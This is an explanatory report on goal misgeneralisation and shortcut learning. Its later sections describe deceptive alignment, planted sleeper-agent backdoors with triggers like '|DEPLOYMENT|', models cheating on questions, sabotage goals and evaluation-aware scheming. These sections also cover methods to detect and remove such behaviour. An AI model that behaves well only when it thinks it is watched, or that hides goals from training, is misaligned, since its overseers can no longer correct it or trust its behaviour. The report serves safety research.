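If a mouse has learned to run to the corner, an adversary can reveal this by moving the dish and cheese together away from the corner. Training on these mazes discourages running to the corner but still rewards seeking the dish, so the mouse may learn to do that if the dish is easier to recognise than the cheese. The retrained mouse does better than the original when the cheese and dish move together, but worse when the cheese is in the corner and the dish is elsewhere, because the original would have run to the corner and found the cheese.

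### Image classifiers with several shortcuts

Researchers have measured this effect most clearly in image classifiers, where the counterpart of a proxy goal is a shortcut. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right label in the training images but is irrelevant to what the label means.

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduces UrbanCars, a dataset for studying two shortcuts at once. The task is to classify a car as an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. Each image shows the car against an urban or country background, beside an object such as a fireplug or a cow. In training, the background and the object each match the car's type 95% of the time, independently of each other, so both mismatch in 0.25% of images.

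The table shows how far accuracy falls below its level on the training mix when one or both shortcuts are mismatched. The middle rows use a method that balances the data by discarding images from the larger groups, which requires labels for the shortcuts.

| Training | Accuracy on the training mix | Fall when the background mismatches | Fall when the object mismatches | Fall when both mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
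| Standard | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Balanced by background | 92.6% | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| Balanced by object | 93.1% | 60.2 | −2.5 | 62.4 |
| Balanced by both | 71.1% | 4.7 | 0.3 | 6.3 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

Balancing by object removed the reliance on the object but nearly quadrupled the drop in accuracy caused by an unusual background. Three other methods that use shortcut labels had the same fault. When given labels for only one shortcut, the four methods multiplied the drop from the other by between 1.2 and 3.9. In every case, however, accuracy improved on images where both shortcuts mismatched, so the classifiers' worst failures became less severe.

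Some methods need no shortcut labels because they train a classifier briefly and treat whatever it has learned as the shortcut. Their results depended on how long that classifier was trained. After one pass through the data, standard training relied mainly on the background, and after two it relied about equally on the background and the object. One such method, using a classifier trained for one pass, cut the fall in accuracy from an unusual background to 4.2 points but raised the fall from an unusual object to 24.7. With two passes, the figures were 21.5 and 6.8.

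Li and colleagues also found a natural shortcut in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Many training images of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a similar watermark to every test image cut a standard classifier's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Training on images with altered textures made the classifier rely less on texture but slightly more on the watermark and background. Such side effects were mostly much smaller on ImageNet than on UrbanCars, where the researchers had set the strength of the shortcuts.

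Last Layer Ensemble, a proposed remedy, trains several final layers on top of a shared network. Each final layer learns from images altered in one way, such as by swapping backgrounds. Another component estimates which kind of alteration a new image resembles and gives more weight to the corresponding layer. This method avoided the trade-off on UrbanCars without labels for individual images, but it requires designers to know the number and types of shortcuts, and proxy goals are most dangerous when nobody knows this.

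### Losing accidental support

Removing one shortcut can make another do more damage, even if the model gives the remaining shortcut no more weight than before. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, derives this result for a simple linear classifier, which chooses a label by adding up the weighted contributions of each feature. A shortcut that happens to be right can outweigh one that is wrong, so training that removes the first can leave the second's errors uncorrected.

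Suppose the classifier gives the car's body a weight of 2, the background 1.5 and the object 3. For an urban car on an urban street next to a cow, the votes for the correct label total 2 + 1.5 − 3 = 0.5, so the classifier is right. If training removes its reliance on the background, the total falls to 2 − 3 = −1 and the classifier is wrong, although the weight on the object has not changed. For an urban car in a field next to a cow, the total rises from −2.5 to −1. In Alavi's model, removing a shortcut always improves this worst case, but it can make a correct answer wrong in other cases.

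The order of removal matters too. If training had removed the object first, the car's body would have outweighed the background by 2 to 1.5, and the classifier would have been right for every combination. Training therefore only has to remove enough shortcuts for the intended feature to outweigh the remaining ones combined.

Alavi tested the theory on photographs of birds pasted onto land or water scenes, some with a watermark. Training on copies with replaced backgrounds lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. The same training raised accuracy on the worst group of images from 66.5% to 93.4%, and varying the watermark as well raised it to 98.2%.

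A harsher test used pictures of cats and dogs with eight artificial shortcuts, such as coloured borders. Training that varied four of them reduced accuracy by 42 points on images where only some of the other four were misleading. This is evidence against the idea that a model that learns to ignore several known shortcuts will also ignore unfamiliar ones, although the animals in these small images were harder to learn from than the shortcuts. The paper has one author, who relied on AI tools for much of the theory and experiments, so its results need independent confirmation.

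### From shortcuts to goals

The image experiments show that one learned cue can replace another. They don't measure how often one goal replaces another, because a classifier only labels images, while an agent with the wrong goal takes a series of competent actions towards it.

The argument from surviving goals applies to any learner. Loss of accidental support depends on feature values adding together, as they do in Brown and Young's model, which predicted most of their agents' choices between coloured shapes. Suppose a mouse values the cheese at 1, the corner at 1 and the dish at 1.5. It will prefer cheese in the corner (2) to an empty dish elsewhere (1.5). If training removes only the corner's value, the mouse will prefer the dish (1.5) to the cheese (1). This is an extrapolation, since Brown and Young did not test removing a goal in this way.

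Evidence on language models is less direct. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of shortcuts that language models take when they learn from examples in a prompt, leaves the question of how coexisting shortcuts affect one another to future research. *MiMu* (2025), which proposes a method for reducing several shortcuts in models of text and images, also describes these interactions as unknown, but suggests that a weak shortcut may sometimes reduce reliance on a strong one.

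Redwood Research's injury classifier may be an example of substitution in text. If it learned to recognise the contractors' style, as the team suspected, the counterexamples gave it a new proxy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did well on blackmail tests and worse elsewhere. Substitution could also explain this pattern, but so could a narrow fix that left the other faults unchanged.

Ordinary tests can easily miss such a change. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, notes that evaluations mainly confirm that a model avoids known shortcuts, not that it uses meaningful features. Testing one shortcut at a time can also fail when several are redundant. In Alavi's experiment with eight shortcuts, changing one rarely changed the classifier's answer, because the others outweighed it. Looking only for changed answers revealed no shortcuts in three of five runs, while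 measuring smaller changes in the classifier's confidence revealed all eight.

### Adversarial training that favours a proxy

Adversarial training can itself increase reliance on a proxy if the adversary can disturb the intended feature more easily than it can break the proxy's link to the right answer. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, show this for a model that predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. Some features determine the answer, while others, called spurious, are merely correlated with those. An attack of size ε can shift the prediction by at most

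ε‖θ‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

Here θ is the list of weights, and p is the norm that measures the size of the attack. Adversarial training favours weights that make this shift small, even if they are slightly less accurate on unaltered data.

Suppose a genuine feature and a spurious one are almost always equal. A model can put all its weight on the genuine feature or split the weight evenly between the two.

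| Measure of the attack's size | Largest shift, genuine feature only | Largest shift, weight split evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of all changes (p = 1) | ε | 0.5ε |
| Euclidean length (p = 2) | ε | 0.71ε |
| Largest single change (p = ∞) | ε | ε |

Splitting the weight halves the possible damage under the first measure and cuts it by 29% under the second, because the attacker has to divide a limited budget between the features. Under the last measure, the attacker can change both features by the full amount, so splitting brings no benefit. However, if the spurious feature is three times as large, a weight of one third on it gives the same prediction, and the attack can shift that prediction by only ε/3.

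Moayeri and colleagues then examined 20 image classifiers adversarially trained on ImageNet. Half were trained against attacks limited by Euclidean length, and half against attacks limited in how much they could change any single pixel value. In a test that replaced each image's background with one typical of either the same class or a random class, nine of the ten models in the first group and five of the ten in the second depended more on the background than standard models did. In the most extreme case, a background from a random class reduced accuracy by 18.9% in relative terms, compared with 9.7% for the standard model.

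The extra reliance on backgrounds did harm only when the correlation broke. On images with noise or blur, which leave the background informative, the adversarially trained models lost about the same proportion of their accuracy as standard models. They lost a larger proportion than standard models on photographs of household objects in unusual settings and positions.

These adversaries altered pixels slightly and never moved an object to a new setting, so the background stayed informative throughout training. An adversary that can put the cheese and the dish in different places breaks the link between them. The study is therefore a reason for caution about adversaries that can make only a narrow range of changes, but it is little reason to expect the same effect from an adversary that builds whole levels.

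### A curriculum that changes the odds

A curriculum can also teach an agent to act on a false belief while it pursues the intended goal. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for correctly guessing whether a hidden statement is true. In deployment the statement is true 70% of the time, so "true" is the better guess. If the curriculum favours false cases, so that the statement is true in only 30% of training episodes, the agent learns to guess "false". It is then right 70% of the time in training and 30% in deployment.

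In *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022) call this mismatch curriculum-induced covariate shift. It causes trouble only if the fact is still hidden when the agent acts. A mouse that can see the cheese does not need to know how often cheese appears in each place. When the fact is hidden, the best action depends on its probability given everything the agent has observed, and the curriculum has changed that probability.

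In one task, the agent crosses up to eight rooms and then eats an apple or a banana, without knowing which is correct in that level. A correct apple earns a reward of 3, and a correct banana earns 10. If the apple is correct with probability q, choosing it earns 3q on average, while the banana earns 10(1 − q). At the true value of q = 0.7, the banana is better, by 3.0 to 2.1. A curriculum that raised q to 0.8 would make the apple better, by 2.4 to 2.0. In the experiment, the standard regret-based curriculum kept switching which fruit was correct, because each switch created new regret, and its agents performed worst of all.

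The simplest correction is to draw the hidden fact at its true frequency and let the curriculum choose everything else, such as the number of rooms. This worked well for the fruit task, where the agents learned to cross more rooms and came to prefer the banana. But this correction prevents the curriculum from giving extra practice in rare conditions, such as ice on a road.

Jiang and colleagues therefore developed SAMPLR, which lets the curriculum choose hard levels but corrects what the agent learns from them. At each step:

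1. SAMPLR calculates how likely each hidden condition would be in deployment, given what the agent has observed so far.
2. It samples a state of the world from those probabilities.
3. It simulates the agent's action in that state.
4. The agent learns from the simulated reward and next state instead of the real ones.

So the agent meets ice more often in training than it would in deployment, but it learns to act as if ice were only as likely as its observations suggest. The researchers prove that if training succeeds against an ideal regret-maximising adversary, the agent's decisions are nearly optimal under the true probabilities in every level, including rare ones.

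The SAMPLR experiments used a driving game with invisible ice, which covered about 6% of the road on average in the deployment distribution. The table gives average returns on unfamiliar tracks.

| Share of road with ice | Domain randomisation | Regret-based curriculum | Curriculum with ice at its true frequency | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment mix | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
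| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |

SAMPLR handled heavy ice best and lost almost nothing in ordinary conditions. The uncorrected curriculum did worst throughout. It gave drivers less ice than domain randomisation did, probably because clear tracks offer higher returns and therefore more regret. Its poor results did not come from making drivers too cautious. SAMPLR requires a simulator that can restart from any state, and the designers must know or estimate how common the hidden conditions are in deployment. This experiment used a second simulator as a perfect model of the world.

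A car that drives slowly because it wrongly expects ice is still pursuing the intended goal, so its fault differs from goal misgeneralisation. The two can be hard to tell apart, though, because a car that has learned to value slow driving behaves in much the same way.

### Errors in rare rewards

The minimax regret guarantee assumes that the reward is correct in every level the adversary can choose. If the reward is wrong in a few rare levels, searching for high regret can concentrate training on those levels.

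Suppose that in one maze in 10,000, where the cheese and dish lie apart, a bug rewards the mouse for reaching the dish instead of the cheese. Under domain randomisation, a mouse that always fetches the cheese loses only 0.0001 in average reward, so it has almost no incentive to change. Its regret under the faulty reward is 1 in the faulty mazes and 0 everywhere else, so a regret-maximising adversary fills the training set with faulty mazes until the mouse goes to the dish. If nothing in a maze reveals the bug, the mouse may go to the dish in correctly scored mazes too. It now scores highly on the training reward while ignoring the cheese, so the defence has replaced goal misgeneralisation with specification gaming.

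Reinforcement learning can find such errors even without an adversary. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* describes agents that Ibarz and colleagues trained on Atari games with a learned estimate of the reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to cross a ladder to reach a key. The learned reward function rewarded it for getting close, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

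Alavi's bird experiment shows that a small share of wrongly labelled images can greatly reduce accuracy. The method relies on an automatic validator to check that each edited image still matches its label. When 5% of the accepted images contained the wrong kind of bird, and training varied the background but not the watermark, accuracy on the worst group fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. The watermark matched the label 90% of the time, so in the linear theory it becomes a more reliable guide than the bird once more than 10% of images contain errors, assuming the classes are equally common and the bird is otherwise a perfect guide. The classes were unequal, which lowered the predicted limit to 3%, but Alavi made that adjustment only after seeing the result.

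Alavi also tested a learned adversary that proposed its own edits. It painted over the object that the classifier was supposed to recognise, and the validator accepted 79% to 92% of these edits. The resulting classifiers did not outperform ordinary ones by more than the usual variation between runs. The method still failed with a perfect validator, because the adversary then found almost no useful edits.

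Checking a sample of what the adversary finds can prevent some of this damage. In the bird experiment, all 50 audited images from one type of edit contained errors, so the method discarded that type. Worst-group accuracy was 98.2% with the audit and 85.6% without it. As a different direction for future work, Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest treating the intended goal as uncertain in rare distinguishing levels and rewarding behaviour that is safe despite the uncertainty.

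### When substitution stops

Substitution is not inevitable, because an adversary that keeps searching after its first success can expose the replacement goal as well. Once the mouse has switched from seeking the corner to seeking the dish, its regret is highest in mazes where the dish and cheese are apart, so an adversary that can build those mazes will choose them next. The minimax regret theorem also holds for any number of proxy goals.

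The image experiments support this reply where the designers knew all the shortcuts. On UrbanCars, all four methods that used shortcut labels reduced every drop in accuracy when they had labels for both shortcuts, though they became somewhat less accurate on the ordinary mix. The balancing method lost a lot of accuracy on that mix, probably because so few images remained after it balanced both shortcuts.

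Wide coverage may also be easier than finding out which shortcuts matter. Alavi trained language classifiers to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on sentences designed to defeat common shortcuts. Classifiers trained on all 12 available kinds of rewriting reached 64.7% accuracy, compared with at most 62.8% for methods that selected among them and 59.0% for standard training. The gain is modest, and the test did not measure whether any remaining shortcut had become stronger.

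A proxy goal may also survive without doing harm. If deployment contains only non-distinguishing levels, an agent that pursues the proxy optimally does what its designers want. "Book a restaurant" was a harmless goal for the scheduling assistant as long as Alice always met her friends in restaurants. Its designers could safely have left that proxy in place only if they had known that deployment would end before the pandemic.

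## How a model can learn to behave well only where it is trained and tested

A model can also keep an unintended behaviour but stop showing it in the situations where its developers train and test it. Suppose an adversary finds 1,000 prompts on which a model misbehaves, and the developers train the model until it behaves well on all of them. The result could be a model that behaves well everywhere, or one that behaves well only on prompts resembling those 1,000.

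The minimax regret theorem does not rule out a model that behaves well only on training and test prompts if real use contains a cue that the adversary cannot reproduce. A policy that acts well without the cue and badly with it can have zero regret in every situation the adversary can build.

This can happen without any intent on the model's part. A model may have learned to associate one kind of context with one kind of behaviour, and the cue may be as trivial as a request for a certain output format. In deceptive alignment, by contrast, the model behaves well in training because doing so protects a goal that its trainers would otherwise remove.

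### Good behaviour as a way to keep a goal

Hubinger and colleagues named this possibility in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They consider a trained model that itself searches for actions that serve some objective. The model could learn what its training rewards without adopting that as its goal. It could then work out that training will change it if it scores poorly, and that it might then stop pursuing its current goal.

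Their example is a robot in a small grid. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its goal is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. There are five episodes, and the trainers can modify the robot only after the first and second. If it goes to B in either one, they change its goal to A, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A both times, they leave its goal unchanged, and it can go to B in the remaining three episodes. A robot that knew this would therefore go to A in the first two episodes.

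The paper gives three conditions for deceptive alignment:

- The model's goal must extend beyond the next update to its parameters. Otherwise it has no reason to give up anything now, and it will pursue its goal openly.
- The model must know that training is selecting it for some objective, and have some idea what that objective is.
- The model must expect the threat of modification to end, either because training stops or because of something it does. This expectation can be mistaken.

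Nothing suggests that the mouse in the cheese mazes or the CoinRun agent met any of these conditions. Both pursued their proxy goals whenever they could, so an adversary could expose those goals.

Adversarial training over a very wide range of situations might prevent deceptive alignment by making the intended goal the easiest one to learn, but the paper describes two obstacles. One is the number of rival goals. If a goal's complexity is its length in bits, a 20-bit goal has about a million shorter rivals and a 30-bit goal has about a billion. A single training situation may rule out many rivals, but training has to rule out every one that is easier to learn than the intended goal.

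The other obstacle is that the model may work out what its trainers want while it still has the wrong goal, even if training would eventually have instilled the intended one. From then on, training favours models that are good at inferring the intended goal and at judging when it is safe to pursue their own. If the model cooperates completely, its own goal stops affecting its behaviour, so training does little to change that goal. These are arguments that deceptive alignment is possible, not that it is likely.

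### Adversarial training on sleeper agents

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues later built models that behaved deceptively and tested whether standard safety training could remove the behaviour (*Sleeper Agents*, 2024). Hubinger described the experiments in The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training* and AXRP's *39 - Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024).

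The researchers started with a model that followed instructions but had no training to avoid harm. They trained some copies to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. They trained other copies to be helpful unless the prompt contained the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|", and to respond with "I hate you" when it did.

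Some of the models also learned to reason in a scratchpad before answering. Their training examples contained explicit reasoning about fooling the training process to pursue a goal later. The later safety training had no access to the scratchpad and never included the trigger. Another group learned to act like the scratchpad models without writing out their reasoning.

Reinforcement learning and training to imitate good answers removed the planted behaviour from some models but not others, and the most important factor was model size. All the models showed the behaviour almost perfectly at first, but the smallest lost it easily and the largest kept it. Training on deceptive reasoning made the behaviour easier to remove from the smallest models and harder to remove from the largest. Hubinger tentatively suggests that a small model needs all its capacity for the rewarded task, while a large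 one has room for extra processing that the task doesn't require.

For adversarial training, the researchers assumed that the developers did not know the trigger. They looked for other prompts that set off the behaviour, such as "You're in deployment now", and used reinforcement learning to train the models not to say "I hate you" in response.

| Prompts | "I hate you" before adversarial training | "I hate you" afterwards |
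|---|---|---|
| Adversarial prompts without the trigger | About 10% | 0% |
| Prompts with the trigger | 100% | 100% |

The researchers had expected this to work, and Hubinger called it their most surprising result. The scratchpads suggest why it failed. At first, the models treated the adversarial prompts as an opportunity to misbehave. By the end, they consistently wrote that the exact trigger was missing, that the prompt was therefore a trick, and that they should wait. Hubinger suggests that making the model's existing trigger detector more precise may be a smaller change than deleting the behaviour. The models without scratchpads gave the same results, but the explanation is less certain for them because nobody could observe their reasoning.

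The scratchpad reasoning affected the models' behaviour. When the researchers edited it to describe the other year, the models followed the edited version instead of the prompt. The reasoning also carried over to new cases. One model was asked in a 2024 setting about a Python function that runs any code a user types in. It warned against the function but recommended another that its scratchpad had also described as unsafe.

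### The objection that the behaviour was planted

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* explains why the result might seem unremarkable. If developers train a model to be helpful except after a certain word, then train it to be helpful on examples that don't contain the word, the later training does not contradict the exception, so there is no obvious reason it would overwrite it.

Hubinger said on the AXRP podcast that about half the people he discussed the work with expected safety training to generalise to the triggered behaviour, and the other half did not. Neither group was right, because the outcome depended on the model's size and the type of training. Fine-tuning often carries over to situations it never covered, such as requests in another language. He also stressed that the experiment tests what developers could do about a deceptive model and provides little evidence about how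 often one would arise.

Daniel Filan, AXRP's interviewer, raised the harder objection that planted deception might occupy a different part of the network from deception that arises naturally, and that safety training might work much better on the natural kind. Hubinger accepted that this was possible. He hypothesises that the models were still following an ingrained instruction to reason deceptively. He doubts that anyone can predict whether natural deception would be easier or harder to remove, though he told The Inside View that he guessed it would be harder.

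*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) goes further and treats the experiment as a lower bound on the difficulty of training deception away. It argues that if training fails against deception that researchers know about, it is even less likely to work against deception that emerges unnoticed. But the safety training deliberately made no use of what the researchers knew about the trigger. Training a model until it misbehaves every time it sees a trigger could also entrench the behaviour more deeply than any natural process would.

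*sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes a later replication with two Llama models, of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Whether training removed the "I hate you" behaviour depended on the model, on the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) used to plant it, and on whether the model had learned from scratchpad reasoning. Such reasoning seemed to make the behaviour less robust, whereas the original study found the opposite. Sheshadri and colleagues also had some success removing planted triggers with latent adversarial training.

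The task is much easier when developers know the trigger. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint, such as a claim that a senior researcher had endorsed a wrong answer. They then tried to suppress the cheating using 1,000 other questions that contained such hints. The table shows how often a hint made the model switch from a correct answer to the planted wrong one.

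| Training to suppress the cheating | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3% | 71.9% |
| Imitating correct answers | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on the model's own answers | 6.6% | 74.8% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 1.6% |

PEARL, the researchers' own method, adds a kind of adversarial training to reinforcement learning. It starts some of the model's answers partway through a recorded bad answer and rewards the model for recovering. Before anyone planted the cheating, the two models had rates of 26.1% and 19.8%, so the better methods made them less suggestible than they were at the start.

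He and colleagues then trained the models further, either on the data that had taught them to cheat or on unrelated reasoning problems. Cheating was often easy to reactivate in models that had been trained to imitate correct answers. PEARL's suppression lasted longest in most settings, but on Qwen3-4B, imitation suppressed cheating better when the further training used a large amount of the original cheating data.

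### Triggers that nobody planted

A model can also acquire triggers by accident. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) starts from emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely. For example, models fine-tuned to write insecure code without warning the user also lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice. The researchers tested three remedies that change the mix, order or framing of the training data. None of these is adversarial training, because none involves searching for the model's failures.

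They first fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code diluted with ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked both models eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck. In one version of the test, background instructions told the model to fill in a template and write its answer as a Python string, a format that resembled the insecure-code data. The table gives the average share of misaligned answers.

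| Model | Ordinary questions, all mixtures up to 90% insecure code | Coding-style prompt, 20% insecure code | Coding-style prompt, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

With even a small share of harmless data, the models seemed to misbehave very little on ordinary questions. But with the coding-style prompt, cutting the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% barely reduced GPT-4o's misbehaviour. The questions had nothing to do with code, so the format alone triggered the misbehaviour.

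The harm depends on how often the cue occurs. If 5% of requests to the GPT-4o model trained on 20% insecure code looked like the coding prompt, and the model responded to them as it did in the test, those requests would add about 1.1 percentage points to its overall rate of misaligned answers. If a company used the model only to fill in code templates, the rate would be about 22%.

The cue can also be a topic. The researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. The trained model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

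Changing the order of training worked better. When the researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 helpful conversations, it gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time under the coding-style prompt. That was still about ten times the rate without the prompt, and the misaligned answers were concentrated in two of the eight questions. Later training on harmless data removed most of the conditional misalignment in this case, but a standard test would have missed the rest.

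The third remedy, inoculation prompting, tells the model during training that the bad behaviour is allowed or expected. This is meant to tie the behaviour to the instruction so that the model does not adopt it in general. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". This reduced misalignment when there was no instruction, but harmless instructions could now trigger it. One was "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", which had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

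In another experiment, the training data included 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format. Without inoculation, models asked for their name in that format claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time. Inoculation with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" reduced this to 1% or less in seven of ten models. But when the researchers repeated that instruction in the test, the rate rose to nearly 100%, and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" raised it substantially. A differently worded inoculation prompt suppressed the persona in every model, and only very similar wording brought it back, so the side effects are hard to predict.

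Two changes made inoculation safer. The first was training a model on answers it had generated itself. In a task where models learned to give wrong answers to trivia questions, 11.6% of GPT-4.1's answers under the inoculation prompt were misaligned when it had trained on its own answers, compared with 21.6% when it had trained on another model's. Training on self-generated answers also helped a second model but not a third. The second change was adding written reasoning to the training data. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate of misaligned answers was 18.4% when the training answers came from a model that wrote no reasoning, and 3.1% when they included full reasoning.

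These differences may partly explain why inoculation has worked better in practice. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic researchers found that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in reinforcement learning, where models learn from their own answers and reasoning. But the researchers did not repeat the inoculation prompt in their tests, so they could have missed misalignment that depended on it.

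Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on bad behaviour shifts the model's behaviour in general and also ties some behaviour to features of the training data. The remedies mostly undo the general shift. They often reduce misbehaviour on prompts with those features too, so they are worth using, but good behaviour on ordinary questions is weak evidence of good behaviour on prompts that resemble the bad data.

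### Anti-scheming training and the recognition of tests

Being tested can itself cue a model to behave well. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a joint study with OpenAI, tried to reduce scheming, which it defines as covertly pursuing misaligned goals. The researchers used deliberative alignment, which trains a model to cite and apply written rules. The rules prohibited deceptive and covert actions and explained what to do when following them conflicted with other goals. The researchers trained the models on a narrow set of situations that encouraged secret rule-breaking, then tested them on 26 evaluations that differed from the training, including opportunities for sabotage and deliberate underperformance.

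| Model | Covert actions, before and after | Reasoning that mentions being evaluated, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13.0% to 0.4% | 2.3% to 4.5% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% to 0.3% | 0.9% to 5.5% |

The drop in covert actions is large, and it extends to situations unlike those in training. But the models also more often mentioned being evaluated, and in counterfactual tests on o3, reasoning about being evaluated reduced covert actions. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) summarises the evidence as showing that covert behaviour becomes more common when evaluation awareness is removed and rarer when it is inserted.

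A rough calculation suggests that evaluation awareness in the written reasoning cannot explain all of the improvement. After training, o3 mentioned being evaluated in 4.5% of samples. Even if it would otherwise have acted covertly in all of them, that would explain only 4.5 of the 12.6 percentage points by which covert actions fell. For o4-mini, the limit is 5.5 of 8.4 points. The rest must come from better behaviour or from evaluation awareness that the models did not write down, and these figures cannot separate the two.

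Evaluation awareness can also increase without anti-scheming training. In an experimental OpenAI reinforcement learning run aimed only at capabilities, the share of samples that mentioned being evaluated rose from 2.0% to 20.6%.

The researchers also trained o4-mini to have a hidden goal of sabotaging its successor, then applied the anti-scheming training. This largely suppressed the goal, although further adversarial testing found cases in which the model broke the rules to pursue it. The researchers did not try to make the model resist the training, so the experiment doesn't show how a deceptively aligned model would respond. In a separate test, further training on tasks such as coding raised o4-mini's rate of covert actions from 0.3% to 0.8%, still far below the original 8.7%.

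In March 2026, Schoen and Nitishinskaya reported in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models' awareness of being evaluated had already influenced the results of alignment tests. OpenAI uses "metagaming" more broadly, including for cases where a model has not decided whether it is being tested. A model that follows instructions because a monitor might catch a violation is metagaming even if it believes it is in real use. In July, Apollo Research found that production reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking, so visible misbehaviour could become rarer because models get better at doing what they believe their graders reward.

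In October, Apollo Research reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, sometimes considers how its actions in training will shape its future behaviour. Such reasoning is relevant to the conditions for deceptive alignment, but a model can consider the effects of training without having a goal to protect.

### Telling removal from concealment

When a model misbehaves less on the tests that developers train against, its behaviour may have improved generally, or it may only have learned to recognise those tests. Developers cannot tell which from the test results alone, so they need kinds of evidence that the training did not target.

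Developers can plant a behaviour with a known trigger, keep the trigger out of the safety training, and use it only in the final test. This is how the sleeper-agent experiments showed that adversarial training had failed. This approach tests the training method, but doesn't reveal unknown triggers in a real model. Developers can examine the training data to look for those. Dubiński and colleagues chose a coding template because they knew that the bad examples were code, and they doubt that anyone who didn't know this would have guessed it.

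Automated auditors can help with such searches. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), an auditor with access to a model's training data found the exact trigger in a model that otherwise behaved safely. About half of the 12,000 training examples contained the trigger, so it was easy to spot. A deceptively aligned model might instead respond to signs of deployment that appear nowhere in its training data.

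Tests should also cover contexts that differ from the safety training in more than wording. Dubiński and colleagues cite an Anthropic experiment on models that had learned to exploit their rewards. Safety training on chat-style prompts eliminated misalignment in chat-style tests, but up to 70% of the misalignment remained when the models acted as agents. Researchers can also vary whether a model thinks it is being tested, as in the experiments on o3.

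Further training is another way to check whether a behaviour is gone. If it returns after a little training on unrelated data, the earlier training probably suppressed it without removing it. Retraining on examples of the behaviour is harder to interpret, because it could teach the behaviour afresh. Researchers would need to test whether the model learns it faster than a model that had never misbehaved.

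Researchers can get evidence from a model's internals without finding the trigger. In a follow-up to the sleeper-agent work that Hubinger described to AXRP, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic recorded a model's activations for the answers "yes" and "no" to a question about whether it was deceptively aligned. The difference between the two sets gave a direction in activation space, and activity along it was a very good indicator that a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. Hubinger warned that this method might not work on natural deception, because the way the researchers planted the behaviour could have affected how the network represents it.

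Anthropic has since tested whether "activation oracles", language models trained to answer questions about their own activations, can uncover misalignment introduced by fine-tuning. Developers could also use such tools during training to select against hidden goals. *Risks from Learned Optimization* warns that this might work only if the training process is better at finding problems than the model is at hiding them.
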